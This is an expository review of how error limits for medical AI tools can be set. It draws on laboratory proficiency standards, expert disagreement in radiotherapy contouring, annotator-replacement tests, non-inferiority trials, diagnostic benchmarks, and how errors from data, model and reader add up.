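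The closest match to natural variation is indeterminacy, where the available information does not settle the answer. Before radiotherapy, for example, an oncologist outlines the region to irradiate, called the clinical target volume, which includes tissue around the tumour where cancer may have spread too thinly for any scan to show. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026), a review, explains that this outline depends on clinical reasoning beyond what the image shows. Oncologists therefore disagree about it considerably more than about the outline of a visible organ. Two careful oncologists can draw different outlines from the same scan without either making a mistake.

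Patient variation is part of what a laboratory measures. When the woman's calcium rises from 2.38 to 2.44 mmol/L, her blood contains more calcium, and a perfect analyser would report both values. Improving the analyser does not reduce her CVI. Expert disagreement, by contrast, is partly error, so it shrinks when experts get better training, clearer instructions or more time. If a hospital ties an AI's limit to that disagreement, the limit includes the experts' error and allows the AI more mistakes when the experts are less careful.

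Laboratory limits also have some connection with harm. According to Ceriotti and colleagues, the body keeps certain substances at a steady level because people develop symptoms when it doesn't. These substances have a small CVI and therefore a strict limit. A limit based on expert disagreement would lack this connection. Experts disagree most about hard cases, which are often dangerous, so the limit would be loosest for those cases.

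Many professional uses of AI would also fail the condition that a test must not be central to a decision. A tool that diagnoses cancer or advises a client to settle a lawsuit plainly is. By the laboratory specialists' criteria, its error limit should be based on outcomes, if those can be established.

### A worked example: measuring tumours

A hypothetical hospital uses an AI tool to measure the diameter of lung tumours. To set a limit on the tool's scatter, the hospital asks several radiologists to measure the same 50 tumours, and the standard deviation of their disagreement is 5 mm. Following the laboratory rule, the hospital allows the AI half of that, a standard deviation of 2.5 mm.

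The radiologists then measure the same tumours again a month later, without seeing their earlier answers. The hospital can now split the disagreement into three parts, much as laboratory researchers subtract the analyser's scatter to find CVI. Differences between a radiologist's two readings show that person's inconsistency, and differences between the radiologists' averages over all the tumours show their lasting habits. The rest is disagreement about particular tumours. The variances of the three parts add up to the total variance.

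| Part of the disagreement | Standard deviation | Square |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist's inconsistency | 2.4 mm | 5.76 |
| Lasting habits of different radiologists | 3.2 mm | 10.24 |
| Disagreement about particular tumours | 3.0 mm | 9.00 |
| Total | 5.0 mm | 25.00 |

Only the 3.0 mm of variation can reflect tumours whose edges are truly unclear, and half of that gives a limit of 1.5 mm. An AI with a standard deviation of 2 mm would fail this limit but pass the limit of 2.5 mm. The 2.5 mm limit is looser because it also includes variation from the radiologists' inconsistency and different habits, which the hospital could reduce by training them.

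Even 3.0 mm is probably too high. A radiologist who mistakes a blood vessel for the edge of a tumour may make the same mistake both times, and this method would count it as indeterminacy. The method therefore gives the hospital only an upper limit on how unclear the tumours are.

The hospital would also need a new reason for the factor of one half. Doctors know that calcium fluctuates and already ignore small changes, so a little extra scatter from the analyser makes little difference. But a doctor who reads "diameter 24 mm" on an AI's report may not know how unclear that tumour's edge is. If the treatment changes at 25 mm, the doctor might act on a meaningless difference.

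### Limits for outlining organs in radiotherapy

Radiotherapy researchers have for years used expert disagreement as a limit on AI error. Before treating head and neck cancer, staff outline the tumour and nearby healthy organs on a scan so that the radiation can avoid those organs. This can take an expert four hours or more. *Deep learning to achieve clinically applicable segmentation of head and neck anatomy* (Nikolov, Blackwell and colleagues, 2018) describes an AI system built at DeepMind that outlined 21 organs in under 30 seconds.

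To set a tolerance for each organ, the researchers compared outlines that three experienced oncologists had drawn on the same seven scans. They measured the distances between the outlines and took the 95th percentile as the tolerance. If 95% of the distances for one organ were under 2 mm, for example, the AI's outline could be up to 2 mm from the reference outline without penalty. The AI's score was the share of the organ's surface that fell within the tolerance. A score of 0.95 means that staff would have to redraw about 5% of the surface.

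Nikolov and colleagues then tested the AI on 24 scans from hospitals whose data it had not seen, and compared its scores with those of radiographers, the staff who often draw these outlines. For 19 of the 21 organs, the AI's score was within five percentage points of the radiographers'. It did worse on the brainstem and the right lens. The researchers treated differences under five points as insubstantial, so their test combined a conventional margin with a tolerance based on disagreement.

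They acknowledge that this tolerance has a weakness. Even for the spinal cord, which software usually outlines well, experts can differ over whether to include the nerve roots. Such differences may widen the acceptable deviation "in favour of the model". Clearer instructions on this point would make the AI's limit stricter, even with the same patients.

Other researchers use the same reasoning more loosely. In *Validation of different automated segmentation models for target volume contouring*, Bakx and colleagues compared two AI models for breast cancer. The models' outlines differed by a statistically significant amount, but the team considered both models clinically useful because the differences were within the range found between human observers. *Geometric and dosimetric evaluation of a commercial AI auto‐contouring tool* reports that the tool's accuracy was largely similar to the published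 consistency between experts for most parts of the body. The study had only one human outline for each patient, so it could not measure how much experts would have disagreed about those patients.

Regulators can instead use earlier software as the benchmark. In July 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared AI Contouring, from the radiotherapy company Varian, because it was substantially equivalent to earlier software. Varian used a previous product to justify its accuracy measures and its method for showing that AI Contouring was no worse.

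### Disagreement is not a fixed quantity

Limits based on expert disagreement would differ widely between organs. Researchers often measure agreement with the Dice score, which is twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes, and runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. In *The emerging role of radiation therapists in the contouring of organs*, four observers agreed closely on the liver, scoring 0.93, but scored only 0.34 on a major coronary artery. If a hospital required the AI only to match that agreement, it would accept an AI outline of the artery that mostly missed an expert's, even though the artery is worth protecting from radiation.

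Part of this range comes from the measure. A small shift in an outline barely changes the Dice score of a large organ but greatly reduces that of a small one. In *Feasibility of automated AI-based contouring and stable radiomic feature assessment*, doctors' outlines had a Dice score of 0.96 for the bladder and 0.59 for the penile bulb, a much smaller structure. The two organs differed far less by distance, with 95% of the gaps between outlines within 2.1 mm for the bladder and 3.4 mm for the penile bulb. A hospital that bases a limit on disagreement should use a measure that relates to the radiation dose, such as distance.

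Disagreement also has several causes, which call for different responses. In the published debate *Three discipline collaborative radiation therapy (3DCRT) special debate*, four specialists who favour AI outlining attribute disagreement to limited image resolution, different readings of guidelines, differences in training, fatigue and bias. Limited resolution makes a case harder for any reader, human or AI, to settle. An oncologist's fatigue calls for rest and does not justify allowing an AI larger errors.

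AI can change how much experts disagree. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, two oncologists outlined the target for 15 patients, first by hand and then by correcting an AI's draft. The overlap between their outlines, measured by Dice score, rose from 0.78 to 0.89, and the 95th-percentile distance between them fell from 15.9 mm to 4.7 mm. A distance limit based on the corrected drafts would therefore be more than three times as strict as one based on the outlines drawn by hand. *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software*, a systematic review, also found that such software reduces disagreement, though less so for complex anatomy.

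The stricter limit isn't necessarily better. The oncologists may have agreed more because the AI's draft was good, or because both accepted the same mistakes in it. The prostate researchers warn about this tendency, known as automation bias. If the draft leaves out a strip of tumour and neither oncologist adds it, they will agree about that strip and both be wrong. A hospital should at least measure disagreement between experts who have not seen the AI's output.

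Expert disagreement is more useful for showing how strict a limit a hospital can check. If oncologists' outlines usually differ by 3 mm, a comparison with one oncologist's outline cannot show whether an AI is accurate to 1 mm. To check a limit that strict, the hospital would need a better reference standard, such as the average of many outlines. But the oncologists' disagreement gives no reason to think a 3 mm error is safe.

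### The Alternative Annotator Test

Many AI tools produce categories or ratings instead of measurements. For these, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a statistical test of whether a large language model (LLM) can replace a human who labels or grades material. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the model labels them too. The test then proceeds in four steps:

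- Set one person aside. For each item, check whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining people.
- Calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
- The model wins against that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin.
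- Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With basic prompts, at least one model passed on eight of them, and better prompts raised this to nine. In one dataset, six trained people rated features of skin lesions that can indicate melanoma. Of the four models that could read images, two passed, and one of those won against all six people. But the models did well mainly on colour and did poorly on shape, including whether a lesion was asymmetrical or had an irregular border. A hospital that looked only at the overall result could miss a weakness on features that matter for diagnosis.

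The margin is the most questionable part for high-stakes work. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 when the model would replace crowd-workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, because replacing experts saves more money. Suppose an expert agrees better with the other experts on 15 of 100 cases, the model does so on 10, and they tie on 75. With a margin of 0.2, the model wins even though the expert did better more often. With a margin of 0.1, 100 cases would be too few for the model to win. The test gives an AI the most leeway where it would replace the most qualified people. That may be reasonable for labelling research data, but a hospital would need to base the margin on harm to patients. Calderon and colleagues suggest that users in high-stakes fields could require the model to win against more than half of the people.

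The test also depends on who the annotators are. Calderon and colleagues warn that somebody could choose weak annotators to make a model look good. They ask users to describe the annotators and report how well they agreed with each other. If agreement is low, users should choose a margin under 0.1 and label more items.

### A margin that grows with disagreement

A successor to the test makes the link between human disagreement and the limit explicit. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, take three human labels for each item, replace one of them with the model's, and check how much agreement falls. They measure agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The fall must be smaller than a margin:

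margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

The model may therefore increase disagreement by at most 10%. If lawyers grading the risk of contract clauses agree at 0.80, the margin is 0.02, and agreement must stay above 0.78 when the model is included. If they agree at only 0.40, the margin is 0.06, three times as large. To allow for chance, the test repeats the calculation on hundreds of random resamples of the items, and the model passes only if it stays within the margin in at least 95% of them.

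Omar and colleagues chose the factor of 0.1 more carefully than laboratory specialists seem to have chosen 0.5. They simulated annotators and models with known true accuracy, and looked for a factor at which most of the models that were better than the humans would pass, but fewer than 5% of the worse ones would. With 200 items and a factor of 0.1, 98% of the better models passed.

They then tested 18 models on 20 real sets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with whichever prompt suited each model best. The strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 sets with at least one prompt. Results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a set about loneliness where agreement between people was 0.90.

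One set of images came with independent correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether passing the test meant being accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works for everyday images, where people were right 94% of the time. It is weaker evidence for professional judgments in which experts may share a mistaken belief, since a model that had learned the belief from them would agree with them.

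The margin becomes meaningless when experts barely agree. In the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass only when human agreement fell below 0.1, because random answers can hardly make such poor agreement worse. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test unless human agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement among the psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues was as low as 0.09 on a similar scale, so a limit based on their disagreement might not exclude even a tool that guessed.

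## Limits based on what current performers achieve

The state-of-the-art model requires only data on how well current performers do, not an estimate of harm or a measure of natural variation. Jones and colleagues explain that a limit based on the best methods in routine use makes the rest catch up with existing technology. If the limit is instead set so that a given share of laboratories can meet it, for example 80%, it puts pressure on the weakest methods but requires no change from most laboratories.

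Suppose 100 laboratories measure the same sample. The best few are within 2% of the target, 80 are within 5%, and 98 are within 9%. A limit of 2% would fail nearly every laboratory, a limit of 5% would fail 20, and a limit of 9% would fail only the two worst. The right limit can't be determined from these results alone, because it depends on whether the aim is to improve the whole field or to catch severe failures.

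### How the United States chose its limits

The US proficiency testing limits in use since January 2025 resemble the 9% in this example. Westgard says the original limits came from the variation that testing programmes observed in the late 1980s. CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022) explains how the agency replaced them, using a method it had proposed in 2019.

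CMS agreed that patient trials would be the best basis for a limit but considered them seldom possible, so it started from natural variation. Published data were available for 53 of the substances that were to get percentage limits. Because CMS couldn't know whether doctors would use a test for diagnosis or for monitoring, it used accuracy goals that combine variation within and between people. Testing programmes then regraded two years of results under two or three possible limits for each substance. CMS looked for limits at which about 1% to 2% of laboratories would fail on a given sample, the same rate as under the old limits.

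For 34 of the 53 substances, the proposed limit was at least as strict as the one based on natural variation. For the other 19, it was looser because current methods could not meet the stricter one.

A laboratory association, AACC, had asked CMS to run a pilot study first, citing doubts among scientists about the data on natural variation. CMS responded to such concerns by saying that errors in the data would not have changed its limits, because it had dropped any limit that proved unworkable in the simulations. This answers the objection, but it also means that the limits, though initially based on natural variation, ultimately depended on how many existing laboratories were expected to fail.

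Performance had improved a great deal since the 1980s, so the same failure rate now produced much tighter limits. A table from the College of American Pathologists, or CAP, lists the old and new limits side by side:

| Test | Old limit | Limit since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin | 7% | 4% |
| Creatinine | 15% or 0.3 mg/dL | 10% or 0.2 mg/dL |
| Triglycerides | 25% | 15% |
| Magnesium | 25% | 15% |
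| Uric acid | 17% | 10% |

Where a limit has two parts, as for creatinine, the wider one applies. At low concentrations, a percentage limit alone can require more precision than analysers can achieve or patients need.

The target value usually reflects current performance too. Artificial test samples can behave differently from patients' blood in some analysers, so programmes generally compare a laboratory with the average of others that use similar equipment. If every analyser of one model reads 5% too high, the average is also 5% too high, and none of those laboratories loses marks for the error. Evaluators could miss shared errors in the same way if they graded an AI model against the consensus of several models trained on similar data.

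CMS sometimes gave the consequences for patients more weight. Although one commenter worried that some testing equipment would fail, CMS halved the fixed part of the limit for lead in blood, from 4 to 2 micrograms per decilitre, because small amounts harm children. It also raised the pass mark for detecting unexpected antibodies before a blood transfusion from 80% to 100%, since a missed antibody can cause a transfusion reaction. Of these examples, the antibody test is the most like many AI tools because it gives a category instead of a quantity. But a perfect score on a few samples is weak evidence of perfect performance. A laboratory that misses 10% of antibodies would still get five out of five antibody-containing samples right 59% of the time.

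For LDL cholesterol, commenters asked for a limit of 12%, the accuracy target of a national cholesterol programme. CMS had the testing programmes simulate that limit and then kept the 20% it had proposed.

### HbA1c at 8% or 6%

The most disputed limit was for HbA1c. CMS first proposed 10%. Many commenters wanted 6%, the figure CAP already used, and several wanted 5%. They feared that manufacturers would let accuracy decline if CMS accepted 10%.

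CMS answered that its limits exist to find laboratories that perform worse than their peers, and that the limits are unsuitable as goals for manufacturers. It also objected that laboratories could fail a tight limit even if their results for patients were fine, because the same federal limit applies to two kinds of sample. Some programmes send out samples that behave like patients' blood, and others send processed material that may not. In the first simulations, laboratories testing the processed material did worse, especially under any limit below 10%. After the comments, CMS asked the programmes to simulate limits of 5%, 6%, 8% and 10%. The new results were better, and CMS settled on 8%.

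CAP kept a 6% limit for the laboratories it accredits that test samples resembling patients' blood. Since 2025 it has graded them separately against that limit and the federal one. Suppose the target is 6.5%, the cut-off for diagnosing diabetes, and a laboratory reports 6.05%. The error is about 7% of the target, so the laboratory meets the federal limit but fails CAP's. Both limits would allow a report of 6.2%, which would also put the patient below the cut-off, and neither was chosen to prevent that mistake.

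A low legal minimum and a higher professional standard can work well together. Jones and colleagues credit CAP's limits with years of improvement in HbA1c tests. CMS pointed out that this progress happened before federal rules covered the test.

### Differences between countries

US, Australian and German limits for chloride range from 3% to 8%. The US limit for bicarbonate, which the US rules call total carbon dioxide, is 20%, while the Australian scheme has used 10% for results above 20 mmol/L. If the target is 25 mmol/L, a laboratory that reports 21 passes in the United States and fails in Australia. Healthy adults usually have at least 22, so that error could make a healthy patient look ill.

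Manufacturers sell much the same analysers in all these countries, so the state of the art can't differ as much as the limits do. Specialists compared ten schemes in Europe, Australia and India after the Milan conference. Nine based their limits at least partly on the state of the art, but they combined it in different ways with natural variation, expert opinion or statistical rules. The Australian scheme describes its limits as aspirational and expects a laboratory that misses one to look for improvements. To derive a number from the state of the art, a scheme must therefore also specify whose performance counts and what happens to those who fall short.

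### Average and best professionals

Limits for AI could be based on the performance of average professionals, the best professionals or other AI systems. The average professional is the most common choice, but using it requires measuring how often professionals are wrong. Error rates vary widely between kinds of work. US laboratories get 1% to 2% of proficiency samples wrong. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, pairs of radiologists working without AI missed 26% of cancers, although some of those cancers may not have been visible on the X-ray.

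In diagnosis, measured human accuracy also depends on the test conditions. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of an AI system called MAI-DxO. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system simulates a panel of clinical experts who jointly decide what to ask and which tests to order. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives figures of 80% for the system and 47% for physicians.

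Physicians who could not look anything up did worse, scoring 22% on the hard cases according to *Better than Doctors*, a Korean news report on the study (Park, 2026). In an earlier version of the research from 2025, 21 doctors scored 19.9% and the AI 85%. Those doctors had no access to textbooks, colleagues or search engines, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. The AI's score hardly changed between the two versions, while the doctors' score rose from about 20% to 36% once they could use references. A hospital that required an AI to be "as good as a doctor" on such cases could defend any threshold between those two figures. Specialists would probably score higher still, and Park reports critics' objection that hospitals normally send cases this difficult to specialists or teams.

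The best professional seems a safer comparator, and about half the Australian dermatologists surveyed wanted diagnostic tools held to that standard. However, the top score in a test is partly luck, so it tends to overstate how accurate the top scorer is. Suppose 20 doctors are equally good and each would diagnose 80% of patients correctly in the long run. If each diagnoses 50 cases, the highest score will typically be around 90%. An AI held to that score would have to be about 10 percentage points more accurate than any of the doctors really is. The hospital can avoid this by testing the top doctors again on new cases and using only the second result.

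### When AI is already better than the average doctor

If an AI is right on 83% of hard cases and doctors on 36%, matching doctors is no longer a useful requirement, because a competing product could get 60% of those cases wrong and still pass. A hospital needs to compare the product with what it would otherwise use, which for a rare disease may be a specialist's opinion in three weeks' time. If its doctors already use an AI, the comparison should be with those doctors using that AI.

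Overall accuracy also doesn't measure how dangerous the mistakes are. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 hard cases, the AI gets 170 wrong and the doctors 640. But the doctors recognise most of their difficult cases and refer them, so only 40 of their errors lead to harmful treatment. The AI gives every answer with the same confidence, and 60 of its errors lead to harmful treatment, so it harms more patients despite being much more accurate. A standard of "as good as a doctor" therefore has to apply to severe errors too, and it should cover knowing when to ask for help.

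### Whether simulated cases can set the benchmark

*SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes how Microsoft's simulated cases work. The AI or doctor sees a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests one at a time. A language model called the gatekeeper answers from the full case record. If the record doesn't include a test, the gatekeeper invents a realistic result. Another model scores the submitted diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the true one, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

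In a simulation, everyone faces the same cases, no patient is at risk, and researchers can test hundreds of rare diseases that a single hospital might not see in years. The system also has to decide what information to seek, which is harder and more realistic than answering a question that already contains all the relevant facts.

The weaknesses matter more when the score is used to set a limit. Journals publish cases like these because the diagnosis is interesting, so the set contains few if any people with nothing seriously wrong and can't show how often an AI would find a disease in a healthy person. An invented test result may also be more consistent with the diagnosis than a real one would be. Some published cases may have been in the AI's training data, but this is less likely to explain the whole gap because the score was similar on hospital records available only to approved researchers.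 EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the study did not establish what would happen to patients.

Laboratories have the same problem with processed HbA1c samples. Before anyone uses such a sample to judge accuracy, they have to check that it behaves like a real one. Nobody has yet done the equivalent check for simulated patients, which would mean testing several AI systems on both simulated and real patients and seeing whether the scores agree.

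Research on real cases is starting to fill the gap. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study by Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center that included patients already treated in the Boston hospital's emergency department. The researchers graded an OpenAI model's diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission, and the model matched and often outperformed doctors. It used real patient information, but its answers could not affect the patients' care. Microsoft has begun a study of current patients with the same hospital.

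For now, simulated cases are good enough to rank systems and reject weak ones. But a hospital shouldn't treat 83% as the accuracy it will get, or 36% as the accuracy of its own doctors.

### Non-inferiority margins

Comparing an AI with current practice in a trial raises a statistical difficulty. No trial can prove that two methods are exactly equal, because chance always leaves some uncertainty. Researchers therefore often run a non-inferiority trial. They choose a margin in advance, which is the largest loss they would tolerate, and test whether the new method is worse by less than that. For a rate of harm, the new method passes if

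upper end of the 95% confidence interval for (new rate ÷ standard rate) < 1 + margin

The Swedish screening trial MASAI used this design, randomly assigning about 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI scored each mammogram for risk of cancer, and two radiologists read those with the highest risk while one read the rest. These radiologists could also see the AI's findings. The main outcome, with a margin of 20%, was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings. Some of these are cancers that the radiologists missed, and others grew quickly after the screening.

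The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI method narrowly passed. With a margin of 15%, the same results would have been inconclusive. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%.

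The reason to tolerate any loss is that breast radiologists are scarce and AI can save much of their time. At the standard group's rate, the 20% margin allowed about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. Reading each woman's scan twice would take 200,000 readings, and a 44% cut saves about 88,000 of them. At worst, then, the margin allowed about one extra interval cancer for every 2,500 readings saved. A health service might accept that exchange if it couldn't find enough radiologists to screen everyone, but probably wouldn't if it had plenty. The Swedish result is more reassuring than the margin alone would suggest, because the AI group had fewer interval cancers than the standard group. But it is evidence only for this way of combining AI with radiologists, not for letting the AI read alone.

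Margins can also compound. If the first AI may be 20% worse than radiologists, and each later AI 20% worse than the one before it, the third could lead to 73% more interval cancers than radiologists did, even though every product passed its trial. To prevent this, researchers can keep comparing new versions with the original standard, or with the best method so far.

### Approving inadequate practice

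The main objection to the state-of-the-art model is that current practice may not be good enough. For 19 substances, CMS set looser limits than those based on natural variation because laboratories could not meet tighter ones, although patients' needs had not changed. If doctors miss a quarter of cases of some cancers, an AI that also misses a quarter would meet a limit based on doctors' performance.

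Supporters can reply that, as with the tight goals for sodium, a stricter limit doesn't create a better test. Jones and colleagues also give the example of patients with high blood sodium, whose level should fall by no more than about 0.3% an hour. Current analysers have a CV of about 0.5%, so they can't reliably detect such a small hourly change. A guideline that called for hourly checks would be impossible to follow, however much patients might benefit. Similarly, refusing an AI that only matches doctors leaves patients with the same error rate they have now.

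This reply is convincing when nothing better exists, but weaker when a better method is on sale and some buyers haven't adopted it. Jones and colleagues recommend looking at all three Milan models even when the final number comes from only one. For an AI tool, a hospital could calculate an outcome-based limit and also measure its doctors' performance. If the doctors meet that limit, matching them is enough. If they don't, the hospital may still accept an AI that matches them, but it should record the difference as a problem to solve and set a date for reviewing the limit.

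### Limits that change with every release

A limit tied to the best available AI avoids approving poor practice, but it may soon be out of date. Developers release new models every few months. A hospital might spend half a year testing a tool against the best system on the market, and a better system might be released before the tool went into use. Vendors could not plan for such a limit, and the hospital would have to replace working tools just because a competitor had improved.

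A better competitor also doesn't always matter to patients. Triglyceride levels vary by 19.7% within a person, while the variation introduced by laboratories across one whole country was under 3.5%. Jones and colleagues calculated that this adds less than 2% to the variation a doctor sees, so an even better analyser would make almost no difference. Likewise, if an AI's remaining errors rarely change what anyone does, a competitor with half as many errors is no reason to withdraw it.

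But a fixed limit becomes too lenient as performers improve. An advisory committee recommended updating the US laboratory limits in 2008, and the new ones did not take effect until 2025, more than thirty years after CMS published the originals. For much of that time, a laboratory could pass with errors that most others had already eliminated.

A reasonable compromise is to set the limit from a named version of the comparator and review it on a fixed date, every year or two. CMS gave laboratories two years' notice of its new limits so that they could change methods and manufacturers could improve their products. The hospital could also separate the minimum for keeping a tool from the standard for buying a new one, much as US laboratories now have separate federal and professional limits for HbA1c. The best current AI would then set the standard for the next purchase, and the hospital would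 have to stop using an existing tool only if it fell below the minimum.

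## How errors in the data, the AI and the human reader add up

The limits described so far each apply to one source of error, such as an analyser, a radiologist or an AI tool. But patients and clients depend on the final decision, which can be wrong because the data are wrong, because the AI misjudges good data, or because the person reading its advice accepts a mistake or rejects a correct answer. A hospital that will tolerate 2% wrong decisions has to divide that 2% among the data, the AI and the reader. It can't calculate the AI's share by subtracting the other two shares, because a good reader also corrects some of the AI's errors.

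For a measured quantity, biases add, and so do the variances of independent random errors. For a decision such as whether to refer a patient, the error rates roughly add if they are small and the errors affect different cases.

### Errors in the input data

Many prediction models take laboratory results as inputs, so they pass on the laboratory's errors. Andersen, Röttger and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Performance Specifications for Input Variables*, traced those errors through the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD). Doctors use this score to judge how ill a patient with liver disease is and who most needs a transplant. In its original form, the score is

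MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 6.43

Bilirubin is a waste product that a failing liver cannot clear, creatinine reflects kidney function, and the INR measures how slowly blood clots. Because the formula uses logarithms (ln), a given percentage error in one of these values changes the score by the same amount whether the value is high or low. A 5% error in the INR changes the score by about 0.5 points, but a 5% error in bilirubin changes it by only 0.2 points.

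A laboratory can therefore divide the same total allowance in different ways, such as by compensating for a less precise bilirubin test with more precise creatinine and INR tests. If the CV is 10% for bilirubin and 2% for each of the other two tests, the score has a standard deviation of about 0.48 points. If the CV is 5% for bilirubin and 3% for each of the others, the standard deviation is also about 0.48 points.

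The effect also depends on the patients' lab values. The formula counts any input below 1.0 as 1.0, so a small error in a creatinine of 0.7 milligrams per decilitre does not change the score, but the same percentage error in a creatinine of 2.0 does.

Andersen and colleagues collected 6,093 consecutive MELD scores and the laboratory results used to calculate them. They added simulated scatter to these results and to an artificial worst-case set, first as much as the desirable limits based on natural variation allow, and then as much as their own laboratory actually had. At the desirable limits, 3.26% of the worst-case scores changed by a point or more. Only 0.92% of the real patients' scores did, but 5.5% of these patients moved to a different risk category, presumably because a score near a boundary can cross it without changing by a whole point. The laboratory's actual scatter moved fewer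 patients.

Andersen and colleagues concluded that the limits based on natural variation were acceptable for every use of the score, and that other combinations of limits could work equally well. Whether 5.5% is acceptable depends on what a change of category leads to. If it only means a check-up a month earlier, 5.5% is probably acceptable. If the category alone determined treatment and the hospital allowed 2% wrong decisions, laboratory error alone would use up that allowance, even if the model made no errors.

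Other models are less sensitive to their inputs. *Analytical validation of a multi-biomarker algorithmic test* found that typical laboratory variation did not significantly change patients' risk categories on a blood-based score that predicts declining kidney function. The suppliers of a model and the laboratories that provide its inputs have to do this analysis for each model, because error limits that suit a test's ordinary use may not suit its use as an input.

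Language models take in words as well as numbers, and two clinicians can describe the same patient differently. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites research by Hager and colleagues in which the performance of clinical language models changed by 8% to 50% when the information was rephrased and by 5% to 18% when it was reordered. Unlike a wrong potassium value, a different wording of the same facts is not an error in the data, so the mistakes it causes belong in the AI's share. A hospital will see these mistakes only if it tests the tool on notes by many different clinicians.

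### Scatter from run to run

An AI's own errors include scatter, systematic error and rare large errors on particular cases. Scatter is the easiest to measure. A language model samples each word from a set of probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* defines repeatability as agreement between outputs under identical conditions, and reproducibility as agreement when conditions differ in specified ways, such as having different users.

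Repeatability varies greatly between models, and the same model's repeatability can vary greatly between similar tasks. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* reports a test in which three models each checked the same chest X-rays for tubes and catheters three times. Each model's agreement with itself was measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For breathing tubes, GPT-4o scored 0.30, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.85 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.92. But Gemini scored only 0.38 for feeding tubes.

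A good average can hide this scatter. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* reports an experiment in which several models answered 54 cases three times each, with each answer scored out of 15. GPT-5.1 had a middling average, but its scores on the same case had a standard deviation of 2.69 points, compared with 1.03 to 1.36 for the other models. On one case its score varied by 11 points. The researchers considered 1.5 points the smallest difference that matters clinically.

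In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, a model's overall performance was similar in three runs, but 3% to 5% of its 408 labels changed between any two runs. That instability matters for a hospital with a 2% limit.

Newer models still give different answers to the same prompt. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) compared repeated runs of 14 commercial deployments that checked documents about medical devices against a list of requirements. None returned the same output every time for every prompt, and 12 changed at least one conclusion. One requirement was that a study of glucose meters include at least two meters and ten measurements at each glucose level. In five runs on the same day, Claude Opus 5.5 concluded once that the document met this requirement, once that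 it did not, and three times that it could not tell. It cited different studies from the document in the two runs that reached opposite conclusions.

Running the model several times and combining the results reduces scatter. If the runs are independent, averaging n scores divides the standard deviation by √n, so averaging four runs would cut GPT-5.1's standard deviation from 2.69 points to about 1.3. A hospital can't average written diagnoses, but it can use the one that most runs give.

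### Why repeating the question leaves other errors in place

Systematic errors are the same on every run, so taking a majority vote across runs doesn't remove them. Suppose two AI tools answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 20% of the time. Tool A has a 20% chance of being wrong on any run of any case, while Tool B is always wrong about the same 20% of cases. If a hospital runs each tool five times and takes the majority answer, A's error rate falls to about 6%, but B's stays at 20%.

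Voting can even make a wrong answer more likely. If a tool gets a particular case right in only one run out of five, a single run is wrong 80% of the time and a majority vote of five runs is wrong 94% of the time.

Most real tools fall between A and B. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how much the share of correct answers in a vote varies:

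variance = p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) / N

Here p is the accuracy of each answer, N is the number of answers, and ρ is the average correlation between them. If ρ is 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. If ρ is 0.3, fifteen answers reduce the variance only as much as three independent answers would, and a thousand reduce it only as much as about 3.3 would.

On some tasks, a model's answers hardly vary between runs. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had language models predict how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. For the group of voters whom the models predicted worst, five runs were no more accurate than one. A vendor could truthfully call such a model highly repeatable, but repeatability doesn't measure how often the model is right.

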